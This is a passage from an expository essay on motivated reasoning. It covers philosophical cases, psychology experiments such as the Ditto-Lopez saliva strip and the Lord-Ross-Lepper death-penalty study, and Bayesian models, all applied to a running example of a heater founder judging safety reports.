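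J. Adam Carter and McKenna argue in *Skepticism Motivated* that such a belief may still be unjustified. They imagine Tim, an impressionable student who trusts whatever opinions the people around him approve of. His family talks about climate science often and accurately, so Tim believes that human activity is warming the planet, and he has heard excellent evidence for this. If he had grown up in a family that scorned climate science, he would have rejected the claim just as readily.

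Epistemologists distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and properly basing the belief on them. Carter and McKenna think that Tim has good reasons to believe the planet is warming, but relies on them only because the people around him approve of them. They conclude that his belief is unjustified and, because knowledge requires justification, that he does not know the planet is warming.

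Carter and McKenna agree that it is sensible to defer to recognised authorities if one has grounds for thinking they are likely to be right, but deny that sharing someone's values is such a ground. They cite survey results that Kahan and two colleagues collected in the United States. On the political left, 78 per cent of people thought most scientists agreed that global temperatures were rising, compared with 19 per cent on the right. But only 20 per cent on the left thought most scientists agreed that nuclear waste could be buried safely, compared with 37 per cent on the right. According to Carter and McKenna, reports by the National Academy of Sciences supported a consensus on both points. People on the left who trusted their own side would therefore have been right about the consensus on temperatures but wrong about the one on nuclear waste.

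Another objection is that Tim does base his belief on good reasons, unlike a racist juror who ignores sound testimony and convicts the defendant out of prejudice. Carter and McKenna answer with the case of Rae, who irrationally believes that only French mapmakers are reliable. She reads an Italian mapmaker's three pieces of evidence for a geographical claim and ignores them. Later she finds the same evidence in a French mapmaker's work and accepts the claim. Her belief now rests on good evidence, but not because the evidence is good. They argue that if Rae's belief is unjustified, Tim's is too.

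The comparison is persuasive for Tim but not for the competitor. Rae would have rejected her evidence, however good it was, if it had come from an Italian. The competitor's hope led him to read the reports, but he would have believed a good result too. The comparison depends on whether the motive determined what someone would accept as evidence or only what they took the trouble to examine.

The most serious difficulty for the argument is that most real cases fall somewhere between Rae and the competitor. Carter and McKenna describe people who believe *primarily* because of something irrelevant, and they concede that the causes of actual beliefs are more complicated than Tim's. The philosopher Jonathan Ellis describes what he calls motivated micro-processes, in which a goal affects someone's reasoning only slightly, for instance by making an objection seem a little weaker than it is. Suppose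 the competitor's hope makes him treat a failed test as five times as probable if the heater is faulty as if it isn't, when the correct figure is four. If he starts with a probability of 0.2 that the heater is faulty, he ends up at about 0.56 instead of 0.5. He is overconfident, but it would be strange to say that he has no justification for taking the danger seriously, since correct reasoning would have taken him most of the way from 0.2 to 0.56.

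Small distortions can add up, though. If he made the same error with ten independent pieces of evidence, his final odds would be about nine times too high (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). A motivated belief can therefore be justified when the motive only prompted the inquiry or made little difference to the result. The case for calling it unjustified gets stronger the more the motive affected the result.

Thomas Kelly defends motivated reasoners by arguing that they may respond reasonably to all the evidence they end up with. Yim replies in *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning* that they may still have mishandled the evidence they started with.

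Carter and McKenna also raise a broader doubt with the case of Diane, who grew up in a family like Tim's but accepts climate science because the evidence strikes her as good. She then reads the research on motivated reasoning and realises that a motive might be influencing her without her knowing. On some theories of knowledge, if she takes this possibility seriously and cannot rule it out, she loses her justification, although she never reasoned from a motive. These theories are controversial, and Carter and McKenna do not insist on the conclusion. The research gives Diane a reason to test her reasoning, but if the mere possibility of a hidden motive destroyed justification, hardly any belief on a contested subject would be justified.

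### What an investigator must show

Diane's worry applies to the investigator too. Ellis thinks our everyday attributions of motivated reasoning are poorly supported. In a passage that Yim quotes, he observes that we usually look for motives when someone disagrees with us, which is also when we are least likely to appreciate the background beliefs behind her reasoning. Yim adds that if biases can be unconscious, the accuser may be the biased one. An investigator can partly avoid this problem by relying on evidence that does not depend on who is right about the heater. For example, someone with no opinion about its safety could establish that the founder objected to an early batch in the autumn but not in the spring.

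To show that the founder made a sound inference, the investigator needs to show that her belief fit what she knew at the time, including anything outsiders did not know, and that different evidence would have led her to a different belief. The investigator does not have to rule out that she had a stake in the answer.

To test for an unmotivated error, it helps to identify the mistake precisely. An investigator can check whether she ignored the base rate, but "she reasoned badly" is too vague to check. The investigator should then look for the same mistake where she had nothing to gain from it or where it worked against her interests, such as when she read reports about her competitors' products.

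To show that a belief is both motivated and irrational, an investigator has to show that it doesn't fit the evidence, as well as establish the goal and the mechanism that Kahan asks for. The misfit is easy to overstate. Jettinghoff's *Believe what you will* describes a newer approach in psychology that reinterprets many apparent cases of motivated reasoning as rational Bayesian updating. The investigator must therefore find out what the founder already believed about her heater and about the laboratory. Her having a strong wish and a bad belief is not enough to show that the wish caused the belief. Better evidence would be that she raised an objection to the unwelcome report that she had ignored when it applied to a welcome one.

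The competitor's belief fits the evidence, but he might have thought badly of the heater whatever the reports contained. To test this, the investigator could give him a favourable report from the same laboratory on another of the founder's products, and see whether he reads it as carefully as the reports on the heater and accepts its findings.

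## Checking whether wanted and unwanted conclusions face the same standard

The founder's two objections to the laboratory's autumn report may be fair, but she raised neither when the same laboratory passed her prototype in the spring. An investigator should compare how much evidence she required before accepting each report's conclusion.

### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people tend to ask whether they can believe a claim they like, but whether they must believe a claim they dislike. The answer to the first question is usually yes, because all but the most outlandish claims have some evidence to support them, and the answer to the second is usually no, because nearly all evidence has some flaw.

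Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), mean the questions "can I?" and "must I?" as a literal description of how people approach evidence. They report that when experimenters asked people which standard of evidence they should use to settle a question, those who wanted to reject the claim chose a paraphrase of "must I?" and those who wanted to accept it chose a paraphrase of "can I?".

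In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people examine bad news for longer. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of their method. Participants put saliva on a test strip, believing that it would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Everyone therefore saw the same result, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. Those with bad news took longer to decide that the test had finished, and more of them tested themselves again. (People who have always felt healthy also have some reason to expect good news and to wait for it.)

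Retesting is harmless if one counts every result, but misleading if one retests only after bad news and ignores the earlier results. The laboratory's test passes 20 per cent of faulty designs. If the founder allows herself up to three independent tests and stops at the first pass, a faulty design has about a 49 per cent chance of passing (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49), even if the laboratory runs every test honestly.

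Being harder to convince can also make people reason better. Dawson and colleagues showed this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, which only about a fifth of people usually solve. They gave 44 Cornell undergraduates a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, and told each student whether their score was high or low. The experimenter then described a study of monks and rabbis. Some students heard that scientists wanted to know whether everyone in the study with high scores had died early, and others heard the same about low scores.

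Each student saw four cards, each standing for one person in the study, with the person's emotional type on one side and an early or late death on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". The students had to choose the two cards that would test the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that high scorers die early, the right cards are "high" and "late death", because only a high scorer who died late could refute it. People often choose "early death" instead, but that card cannot refute the hypothesis, because low scorers could die early too.

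Of the 24 students whose own type the hypothesis threatened, 11 (46 per cent) chose correctly, compared with 2 of the other 20 (10 per cent). Neither the wording of the hypothesis nor the student's type made a significant difference by itself. Most students in both groups picked the first correct card, so the gap came from the "late death" card, which people usually overlook. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few students, but threatened participants also did much better in a second study, which used an unpleasant stereotype instead of an early death. Earlier researchers had found that offering money for the right answer helped little.

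So the founder may have reasoned better about the autumn report, which she disliked, than about the spring report, which she liked. Her objections to the autumn report might be the most careful thinking she did all year. It would be more useful for an investigator to find out what she failed to ask about the spring report than to attack those objections.

### Counting weak evidence when it is welcome

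A double standard can also affect whether someone treats information as evidence at all. Jettinghoff asked 445 Americans about their attitudes to guns and then had them read about a public meeting on a proposed ban on carrying concealed handguns. Some read a local doctor's story about a shooting he had witnessed in a shop, and others read about an economist's study of crime in several hundred cities. In each case, half read a version suggesting that bans make communities safer and half read a version suggesting the opposite. They then said whether a logical truth-seeker would count the information as evidence, whatever their own position on gun bans. Participants said yes about 94 per cent of the time when the information suited their attitudes and 75 per cent when it did not.

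Oddly, participants were not significantly more likely to count the large study as evidence than the single story. Jettinghoff suspected that the public meeting setting had confused them, since elected officials might reasonably listen to a constituent's story even if it proves nothing. He dropped the meeting from a second experiment, in which 336 people each judged four items: an economic study, a citizen's experience, an opinion poll and a pastor's opinion. Participants now clearly distinguished the study from the rest, but they still called welcome information evidence 49 per cent of the time and unwelcome information 18 per cent of the time. About 12 per cent of those who judged the study first counted the citizen's story as evidence, compared with about 26 per cent of those who judged the study last. Standards can therefore shift for reasons unrelated to wishes, so an investigator should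 check what else the founder had been reading.

Jettinghoff puts most weight on the weak items, such as anecdotes. A person with good grounds for her view may reasonably suspect a mistake in a study that contradicts it. But those grounds do not justify counting one citizen's experience as evidence about a national policy just because it agrees with her. Participants also meant more by "evidence" than slight relevance. Across three of his experiments, those who called an anecdote evidence rated its quality at about 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, not far below the 2.4 that people gave a scientific study they accepted as evidence. Those who did not call the anecdote evidence rated it at about 0.4.

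His argument is strong for anecdotes but weaker for opinions. If I am confident that gun bans work, a pastor who agrees with me may seem better informed than one who doesn't, and I might reasonably give his opinion more weight. But that would not justify treating it as nearly equal to a study.

### The cost of each mistake

Gilovich's two questions describe the double standard but don't explain why people have one. In 1993, the psychologist James Friedrich proposed that people test their beliefs mainly to avoid the mistakes with the worst consequences for them, and only secondarily to find the truth. In a similar account from 1996, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman proposed that a person stops testing a claim once she is confident enough to accept it or doubtful enough to reject it. How confident she must be depends on how bad it would be to accept a falsehood or reject a truth, compared with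 the effort of gathering more information. Kunda traced a related idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people often stop looking once they find an option that is good enough.

Mele uses these accounts to explain how people can deceive themselves without intending to. If it would be painful for the founder to believe wrongly that her heater is dangerous, she will need less evidence to believe that it is safe. This can happen without her working out, or even being aware of, how bad each mistake would be. The same account applies to a jealous husband who believes what he dreads. Trusting an unfaithful wife seems to him a worse mistake than suspecting a faithful one, so he needs very little evidence to suspect his wife.

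A simple calculation shows how the costs set the threshold. Suppose that the founder must either accept or reject the claim that her heater is safe, and that *p* is the probability that it is. If she accepts the claim, she is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of false acceptance. If she rejects it, her expected cost is *p* × the cost of false rejection. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

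*p* > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

Suppose selling a dangerous heater would be nine times as bad as delaying a safe one. The threshold for accepting that the heater is safe is then 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If her evidence makes this only 0.7 probable, she should not accept it.

Now suppose rejecting the claim when it is true would also hurt her by 8, because she would be giving up a good design she loves. The harm from false rejection rises from 1 to 9, and the threshold falls to 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5. She now accepts the claim at 0.7, although her evidence has not changed.

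This example assumes that rejecting the claim hurts her only if the heater is safe. But thinking badly of her own design might hurt just as much if the design is bad. In that case she suffers the loss of 8 whenever she rejects the claim, and accepting it has the lower expected loss when 9 × (1 − *p*) is less than *p* + 8, that is, when *p* is above 0.1. She would then believe that the heater was safe even if her evidence made it 80 per cent likely to be dangerous. An investigator who suspects such a loss should therefore ask whether it comes from being wrong or simply from holding the unwelcome belief.

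### A changed threshold or a changed probability

Wanting the heater to be safe might lower the founder's threshold for calling it safe, or it might raise the probability she gives to that claim. Suppose a colleague with no stake in the launch sees the same evidence and puts the probability at 0.7. If the founder also says 0.7 but only she calls the heater safe, they differ in their thresholds, whereas if she says 0.95, they differ in their probabilities. The investigator should therefore ask for a probability as well as a verdict.

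A change in the threshold can also change the estimate. Someone with a low threshold stops looking sooner and may never find the evidence that would have lowered her estimate. Her estimate may honestly reflect the evidence she has, but her wish affected how much she collected.

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, built a model of motivated reasoning in which wishes act only after the person has worked out the probabilities. The mind first applies Bayes' rule unconsciously, then works out the expected value of accepting each hypothesis and settles on the one with the higher value. The person is conscious only of the resulting belief. Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because of what we stand to gain if he exists, and suggests that people already form many of their beliefs this way.

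In one of his examples, a person's evidence makes it 0.2 probable that the climate is changing dramatically. Believing this is worth 10 to her if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If the opposite belief has an expected value of only 2, she will believe that the climate is changing dramatically, even though her unconscious estimate of the probability is only 0.2.

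The threshold formula follows from Rigoli's rule if we define the cost of each mistake as the value a person loses by making it instead of judging correctly. In his model, merely hoping a claim is true need not affect the threshold, because only benefits that depend on what the person believes make a difference. If the founder would be 8 better off in a world where her heater is safe, whatever she believes about it, the 8 counts equally towards accepting and rejecting the claim and cancels out.

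A strong desire to be right doesn't make someone cautious in this model either. It makes both mistakes worse by the same amount, which moves the threshold towards 0.5. If we add 90 to the founder's original figure for each mistake, the threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.52 (99/190), and she would again call the heater safe at 0.7. Someone who cares only about being right will accept whatever is more likely than not. The founder needs a high threshold because one of the two mistakes could burn down a customer's house.

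Rigoli contrasts his model with one in which people give a higher prior probability to whatever they would like to be true. That alternative predicts general optimism, but he finds the evidence for this mixed. He finds more consistent support, though from fewer studies, for the idea that judgements depend on the consequences of mistakes. In a 2009 experiment, Adam Harris and colleagues described a child who picked and ate apples in an orchard where some were deadly. Participants estimated the probability that the child would pick a deadly apple, and their estimates were higher when the child's father could respond to them by putting up a fence than when he could do nothing.

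This result supports Rigoli, but it makes an investigator's work harder. The participants' estimates changed with the costs even though they were only estimating a probability, not deciding whether to accept a claim. If the founder knows that her answer will determine whether the launch goes ahead, she may shade it in the same way. Rigoli's measure of confidence has a similar problem. He defines confidence as the gap in expected value between the chosen belief and its nearest rival, which is 1.6 in the climate example. By this measure, someone could become more confident because a belief had become more valuable to her, without learning anything new. It may help to ask the founder for a forecast that won't affect the launch, such as how many of ten units already in a customer's warehouse would overheat.

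Rigoli offers no new data and accepts that the model is flexible enough to look partly like a "just so" story. We can explain almost any belief by inventing suitable values. The founder's belief supports the model only if we have independent evidence of what she stood to gain or lose by holding it.

### When a threshold may move

Requiring more evidence for a conclusion because being wrong about it would do more harm is not in itself a sign of motivated reasoning. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide when their evidence is strong enough, and that this should depend on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Clifford's rule against believing on insufficient evidence leaves open how much is sufficient. His shipowner was responsible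 for the lives of everyone on board, so by Rudner's argument he needed strong evidence that the ship was safe.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave others to decide what to do. On Jeffrey's view, the founder could say that the heater is 70 per cent likely to be safe and postpone the launch without settling whether it is safe. The consequences of being wrong would then affect her decision but not her belief. Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the probability is correct. We don't need to resolve this dispute to diagnose motivated reasoning, because the same question about the consequences arises whether they affect what the founder believes or only what she is willing to act on.

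We can check these costs by asking whether someone who did not care how the answer came out would endorse them. A safety engineer from another industry, with no connection to the founder, would agree that selling a dangerous heater is much worse than delaying a safe one. She would also count real losses from a delay, so if missing the winter season would put the founder's employees out of work, she might raise the cost of false rejection from 1 to 3, which would lower the threshold to 0.75. But she would not add 8 for the misery the founder would feel if she had to think badly of her design. At 0.7, the engineer would still decline to call the heater safe.

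The engineer would not demand equal evidence for every conclusion. If wrongly calling the heater safe is nine times as bad as wrongly holding it back, she would want a probability of at least 0.9 that it is safe before calling it safe, but would hold it back if the probability of danger were just above 0.1. When a patient has alarming symptoms, a doctor may reasonably order a second scan if the first finds no tumour, but act at once if it finds one. Both require more evidence to accept good news than bad. A founder who did the same with reports about her company would be holding welcome and unwelcome reports to different standards, but this would not be wishful thinking.

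Failing this test does not prove that someone reasoned wishfully. The salesman who will change jobs before the complaints arrive would lose little by being wrong about the heater. The engineer would reject the salesman's low threshold because it ignores the customers, but the salesman's fault may be selfishness rather than wishful reasoning. He may not even believe that the heater is safe, only that it is safe enough for him to sell.

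Loyalty is harder to classify. Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo's *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* tested whether people think moral reasons can change how much evidence a belief requires. In the first study, 839 Americans each read one of six stories. In one, Adam learns that police have found cocaine in the college room of his childhood friend John, who has also been seen with drug dealers. John says the cocaine is not his and asks Adam to trust him. Participants estimated what a perfectly detached artificial intelligence would conclude from everything Adam knew, and then said what Adam ought to believe.

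Across the six stories, participants thought on average that the evidence made the hopeful belief 31 per cent probable, but that the main character ought to put it at 41 per cent. They also said how optimistic and how pessimistic someone could be while staying consistent with the evidence. In John's case, they let the detached observer put the probability of his innocence as high as 58 per cent and let Adam go up to 67. The difference was smaller across all six stories, at 50 per cent against 54, and it appeared clearly in only three. On average, participants did not let the characters be more pessimistic than the detached observer, so they were not just allowing for human imprecision.

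About 17 per cent of participants said that the character ought to hold a more optimistic belief than they themselves thought the evidence allowed. A third said this when the story was about a newly married man whose chance of divorce was 70 per cent, according to a study of similar couples. Recommending a belief that one thinks the evidence rules out is different from requiring less evidence for it, and much harder to reconcile with caring about the evidence at all.

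The second study compared a moral reason with a mere preference. Each of its 1,021 participants read one of four stories. In the one about John, Adam had shared everything he knew with Jasmine, who was no longer close to John. In the hopeful version, Adam believed in John's innocence out of loyalty, while Jasmine believed in it because she disliked thinking that anyone used drugs. Although the two characters had the same evidence, participants across the four stories rated the evidence for the hopeful belief as more sufficient when the believer had a moral reason (3.9 on a seven-point scale) than when they had only a preference (3.4).

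The participants who read about John were strangers to him and had nothing to gain from his innocence, so they were in roughly the engineer's position. Many of them thought the harm of wrongly suspecting a friend should count, and they gave less weight to Jasmine's preference. So if Adam asks for more evidence before he thinks badly of John, an investigator cannot dismiss his standard as wishful just because it favours the conclusion he wants. But a standard that many people accept may still be a bad one. Clifford would have rejected this one, and people who share a moral outlook may also share its blind spots.

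People's views about how they should reason may also affect how they do reason. In another of Jettinghoff's studies, participants who approved of letting feelings and social ties influence beliefs showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved did not. But when Jettinghoff gave participants a moral motive, even those who said beliefs should follow the evidence promoted anecdotes that suited it.

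The founder has no comparable duty of loyalty to a heater. The investigator should ask her how bad each mistake would be, and separately ask someone with no stake in the launch. Anything she wrote down before the results came in is especially useful. If she agreed in the summer to stop the launch if two units in ten failed, but asked for a bigger sample only after three had failed, she changed her standard after seeing bad results. She might still have a good explanation, such as having learned in the meantime that the laboratory had wrongly failed another company's heater, which would give her reason to trust its failures less.

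## Ruling out different starting beliefs

The founder held the autumn report to a higher standard than the spring one, but perhaps not because of the launch. If she already had good grounds for believing that the heater was sound, she had reason to check a report that contradicted this belief more carefully, whatever she wanted to be true. The same explanation could also fit the results of the best-known experiment on biased reasoning.

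### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied what happens when people who disagree read the same mixed evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents with strong, consistent views. The supporters believed that the death penalty deters murder, the opponents doubted it, and both groups thought that research supported their view.

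Each student read about two studies that the experimenters had made up. One found that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other found that it did not. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, while the other followed murder rates over time, and the experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion. A student first read a card with only one study's result and reported any change in her views. She then read a second card describing the method and some criticisms of it, rated the study, wrote an essay explaining her ratings, and again reported any change in her views. She repeated these steps with the other study.

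The ratings could run from −8 to 8, and these were the averages:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done was the study that found deterrence? | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done was the study that found none? | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Lord and colleagues called this pattern biased assimilation. They also concluded that the mixed evidence had driven the two groups further apart, which they called attitude polarisation. After reading both studies, supporters reported moving an average of 1.5 points towards capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points away from it.

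The evidence for polarisation is much weaker than the evidence for biased assimilation, because it consists of students' own reports of how their views had changed. To answer accurately, a student had to remember her earlier view, compare it with her present one and work out how much of the difference was due to the study. Reporting which side she was on would have been easier, especially just after she had defended that side in an essay.

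Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got much the same results, including the self-reported polarisation. But they point out that no replication has found polarisation by comparing people's answers before and after the evidence. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao did conclude in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that mixed evidence makes some people more extreme, though not often.

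Guess and Coppock mainly object that the original experiment had no control group. Their 118 participants were part of a larger experiment that randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. When Guess and Coppock compared these groups, they found that both supporters and opponents had moved in the direction of the evidence.

Comparisons of this kind matter because people's answers can change for other reasons. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, asked 124 students twice about six issues, such as animal testing and school uniforms, and gave each student arguments on only three of them. Students with extreme opinions tended to give more moderate answers the second time, even on issues they had read nothing about. They rated arguments for their own side more highly, as the students in 1979 did. But one-sided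 arguments moved them towards the side the arguments favoured, and balanced arguments left their average opinion unchanged.

People rarely seem to become surer of a belief after reading evidence against it. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (Tappin and Gadsby, 2019) cites five experiments by Wood and Porter, with more than 10,000 participants and 52 political topics, in which this never happened. If it happened regularly, it would be hard to explain by different starting beliefs.

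### How honest people can disagree about a source

The ratings are the more reliable result, but the students could have marked down a study for reasons other than disliking its conclusion. Lord and colleagues had picked students who thought that research already favoured their side, and anyone who believes that most studies agree with her has some reason to suspect one that doesn't.

Tappin and Gadsby repeat an example from the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green. A manager has reviewed an employee's work for the past year, spoken to a dozen of his co-workers and concluded that he is doing a bad job. Then one last co-worker says that the employee is very capable. The manager had no prior reason to think this co-worker less reliable than the others. But because all the other evidence points the other way, the co-worker is more likely to be a poor judge, or to have seen the employee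 on an unusually good day, than to be right. The manager can conclude this without wishing the employee any harm. Hahn and Harris (2014) similarly argue in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* that what a source says is evidence of how reliable it is, and is often the only such evidence we have.

Suppose an inspector whom nobody knows is equally likely to be someone who always tells the truth or someone who answers yes or no by flipping a fair coin. Two engineers with no stake in the launch hear him say that the heater is not safe. The first had put the probability that it is safe at 0.9, because he has used the same components for years. The second had put it at 0.1, because she once saw a similar design catch fire.

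Imagine 40 cases like the first engineer's. The heater is safe in 36 of them and unsafe in 4, and in half of each group the inspector is truthful. In the safe cases, the 18 truthful inspectors all say that the heater is safe, but 9 of the 18 who answer at random say that it isn't. In the unsafe cases, both truthful inspectors and one of the two who answer at random say that it isn't safe. That makes 12 cases in which the inspector says the heater isn't safe. It is safe in 9 of those 12, so the first engineer should now put the probability that it is safe at 0.75. The inspector is truthful in 2 of the 12, or 17 per cent.

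For the second engineer, the heater is safe in 4 cases and unsafe in 36. The safe cases produce one denial and the unsafe cases produce 27. Truthful inspectors make 18 of these 28 denials. She should therefore put the probability that the heater is safe at 1/28, or about 4 per cent, and the probability that the inspector is truthful at 18/28, or about 64 per cent.

| | First engineer | Second engineer |
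|---|---|---|
| Heater is safe, before the statement | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Heater is safe, after it | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Inspector is truthful, before the statement | 50% | 50% |
| Inspector is truthful, after it | 17% | 64% |

The engineers began with the same opinion of the inspector and heard him say the same thing. One now thinks he was probably guessing, and the other thinks he was probably telling the truth. Neither has made a mistake or wanted a particular answer, and both have become less confident that the heater is safe.

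Suppose a second unknown inspector says the heater is safe. The two statements cancel out, so both engineers return to their starting probabilities. The first engineer should now think it 60 per cent likely that the inspector who agrees with him is truthful, and 7 per cent likely that the other one is. The second engineer's figures for the two inspectors are reversed. Their ratings have the same pattern as the students' ratings in 1979, although the engineers haven't polarised and neither wanted a particular answer.

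The students may still have been biased. But Lord and colleagues could not randomly assign them to favour or oppose the death penalty, so those who wanted different conclusions also started with different beliefs. Low ratings also don't show that the evidence had no effect. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) imagines a progressive whose uncle argues for a wall on the Mexican border. She may end up furious with him and still be slightly more willing to spend money on other border security.

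### What determines the weight of the evidence

Kahan asks what determines the weight, or likelihood ratio, that someone gives to new evidence. He writes for the Cultural Cognition Project, a research programme on how people's values shape their view of risks.

| | What determines the weight | How the founder would treat the failed test |
|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian updating** | How much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false | She counts it as four to one in favour of a fault, whatever she believed before and whatever she wants |
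| **Confirmation bias** | What the person already believes | She discounts it because she already thought the heater sound |
| **Motivated reasoning** | A goal other than accuracy | She discounts it because she wants to launch |

The case of the two engineers fits Kahan's account of Bayesian updating, even though their opinions of the inspector depended on what they already believed. Both gave his statement the same weight. He was three times as likely to call the heater unsafe if it was unsafe (27 cases in 36) as if it was safe (9 in 36), so each of them divided the odds that it was safe by three. Their disagreement about the inspector resulted from that calculation and did not affect how much either of them changed the odds.

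The first engineer would have gone wrong if he had used his new opinion of the inspector to discount the statement that led him to it. Suppose he first decided that a man who calls this heater unsafe is only 17 per cent likely to be truthful, and then used that figure to decide how much to change his mind. Such an inspector would be only 1.4 times as likely to call an unsafe heater unsafe as to call a safe one unsafe. The engineer would have put the probability that the heater was safe at about 0.87 instead of 0.75. By counting his prior twice, he would have shown confirmation bias in Kahan's sense, although he still had no stake in the answer.

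He can, however, properly apply his new opinion of the inspector to claims about other subjects. If the inspector then says that an unrelated kettle is dangerous, the first engineer should give this a likelihood ratio of 1.4 and the second should give it 4.6. Two people can therefore start with equal trust in a source, reason correctly, and respond very differently to its later claims.

Kahan notes that motivated reasoning often looks like confirmation bias, because the same goal can shape both a person's initial beliefs and how she treats later evidence. He thinks the two can be distinguished when someone has no real prior belief, as with a new technology like nanotechnology, or when her goal and her prior belief point in opposite directions. If the founder had privately suspected a fault but still wanted to launch, confirmation bias would have made her accept the failed test too readily,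 while motivated reasoning would have made her resist it.

Other writers define motivated reasoning differently. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, note that researchers often treat the wish to keep an existing belief as a directional goal, which makes confirmation bias a form of motivated reasoning. An investigator can use either definition, but should say whether the founder was protecting an old belief or serving another interest, such as the money that depends on the launch.

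### When it is reasonable to resist evidence

Druckman and McGrath argue that distrust of a source can look like motivated reasoning. Suppose two people who doubt climate change read the same scientific report and reject it. One rejects it because it contradicts what he believes. The other wants to get the answer right but has little trust in scientists. Neither changes his mind, so we cannot tell them apart by comparing their beliefs before and after. Druckman and McGrath call this the observational equivalence problem. It is hard to avoid because people tend to find sources credible when those sources share their views.

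The difference matters when trying to change their minds. A report might persuade the second man if it came from a source he trusts, but the first would probably find fault with that report too. An investigator could let the founder choose a laboratory she trusts to repeat the test, as long as she commits to that laboratory before the result is known.

People may also disagree about what a piece of evidence means. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, used diagrams of how hypotheses and data depend on one another to show that two people with opposing beliefs should sometimes both become more confident after seeing the same data. Suppose a test shows that the heater's casing gets hot. The founder believes that the casing draws heat away from the coil, so she thinks a hot casing is twice as probable if the heater is safe as if it is dangerous. An outside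 engineer believes that the casing gets hot only when the coil is overheating, so he thinks a hot casing is twice as probable if the heater is dangerous. If she started with a probability of 0.8 that the heater is safe and he started with 0.2, she should move up to about 0.89 and he should move down to about 0.11. An investigator who saw only these numbers might accuse both of bias. To check, the investigator would need to find out how the casing works and what the founder and the engineer each knew about it.

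Thomas Kelly points out that motivated reasoners may respond reasonably to all the evidence they end up with. That evidence includes any faults they find by looking harder. If the founder spends an evening on the autumn report and discovers that the laboratory ran the heaters at the wrong voltage, she would be wrong to ignore that, whatever her reason for looking.

Kelly's argument is sound about the voltage. But the founder also knows that she never spent an evening checking the spring report as she did the autumn one. The same laboratory might have made the same mistake in the spring, so she should be less sure of that result too. If she discounts only the autumn report, she is ignoring the fact that she scrutinized the two reports unequally.

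Even people with no stake in an answer tend to revise their beliefs too little. Hahn and Harris describe experiments from the 1960s in which people saw coloured chips drawn from one of two bags and judged which bag the chips came from. People revised their judgements in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' rule requires. If the founder moved only from 0.2 to 0.35 after a failed test, when she should have moved to 0.5, she might be showing the same general caution.

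### When starting beliefs explain too much

A defender who can freely choose the founder's starting beliefs can excuse almost anything. Coppock imagines climate sceptics who put the probability of climate change at 0.01. They think scientists can write almost anything they like, so they expect a report of global warming with probability 0.99 if climate change is real and 0.98 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, such a report should raise their probability only from 0.01 to 0.0101. Someone who believes that NASA faked the moon landings can even treat film of a rocket taking off as further evidence of the fraud, because NASA would broadcast such film to make the fraud convincing. Coppock concludes that Bayesian reasoning is compatible with changes in belief of any size, in either direction.

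Tappin and Gadsby accept that this counts against both sides. Neither the 1979 ratings nor a Bayesian model that fits them shows whether the students reasoned well or badly. So without independent evidence of what the founder's prior was, saying that she was simply following it explains no more than saying that she believes what suits her.

Whatever beliefs they start with, ordinary Bayesian reasoners cannot expect their beliefs to shift in a predictable direction, as the philosopher Kevin Dorst explains in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. The probability someone gives a claim now must equal the average of the probabilities she might give it later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

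In the heater example, the founder starts with a probability of 0.2 for a fault and should expect the test to fail about 32 per cent of the time. A failure would raise her probability to 0.5 and a pass would lower it to about 0.06, so the weighted average equals her starting 0.2 (0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.06 ≈ 0.2). If she would instead stay at 0.2 after a failure but still drop to 0.06 after a pass, the average would be about 0.1. She could then predict before the test that the result would probably lower her probability and could never raise it. No prior, and no opinion of the laboratory, would make that consistent. Dorst thinks people whose beliefs shift predictably can still be rational, but he has to give up standard Bayesian assumptions to defend them.

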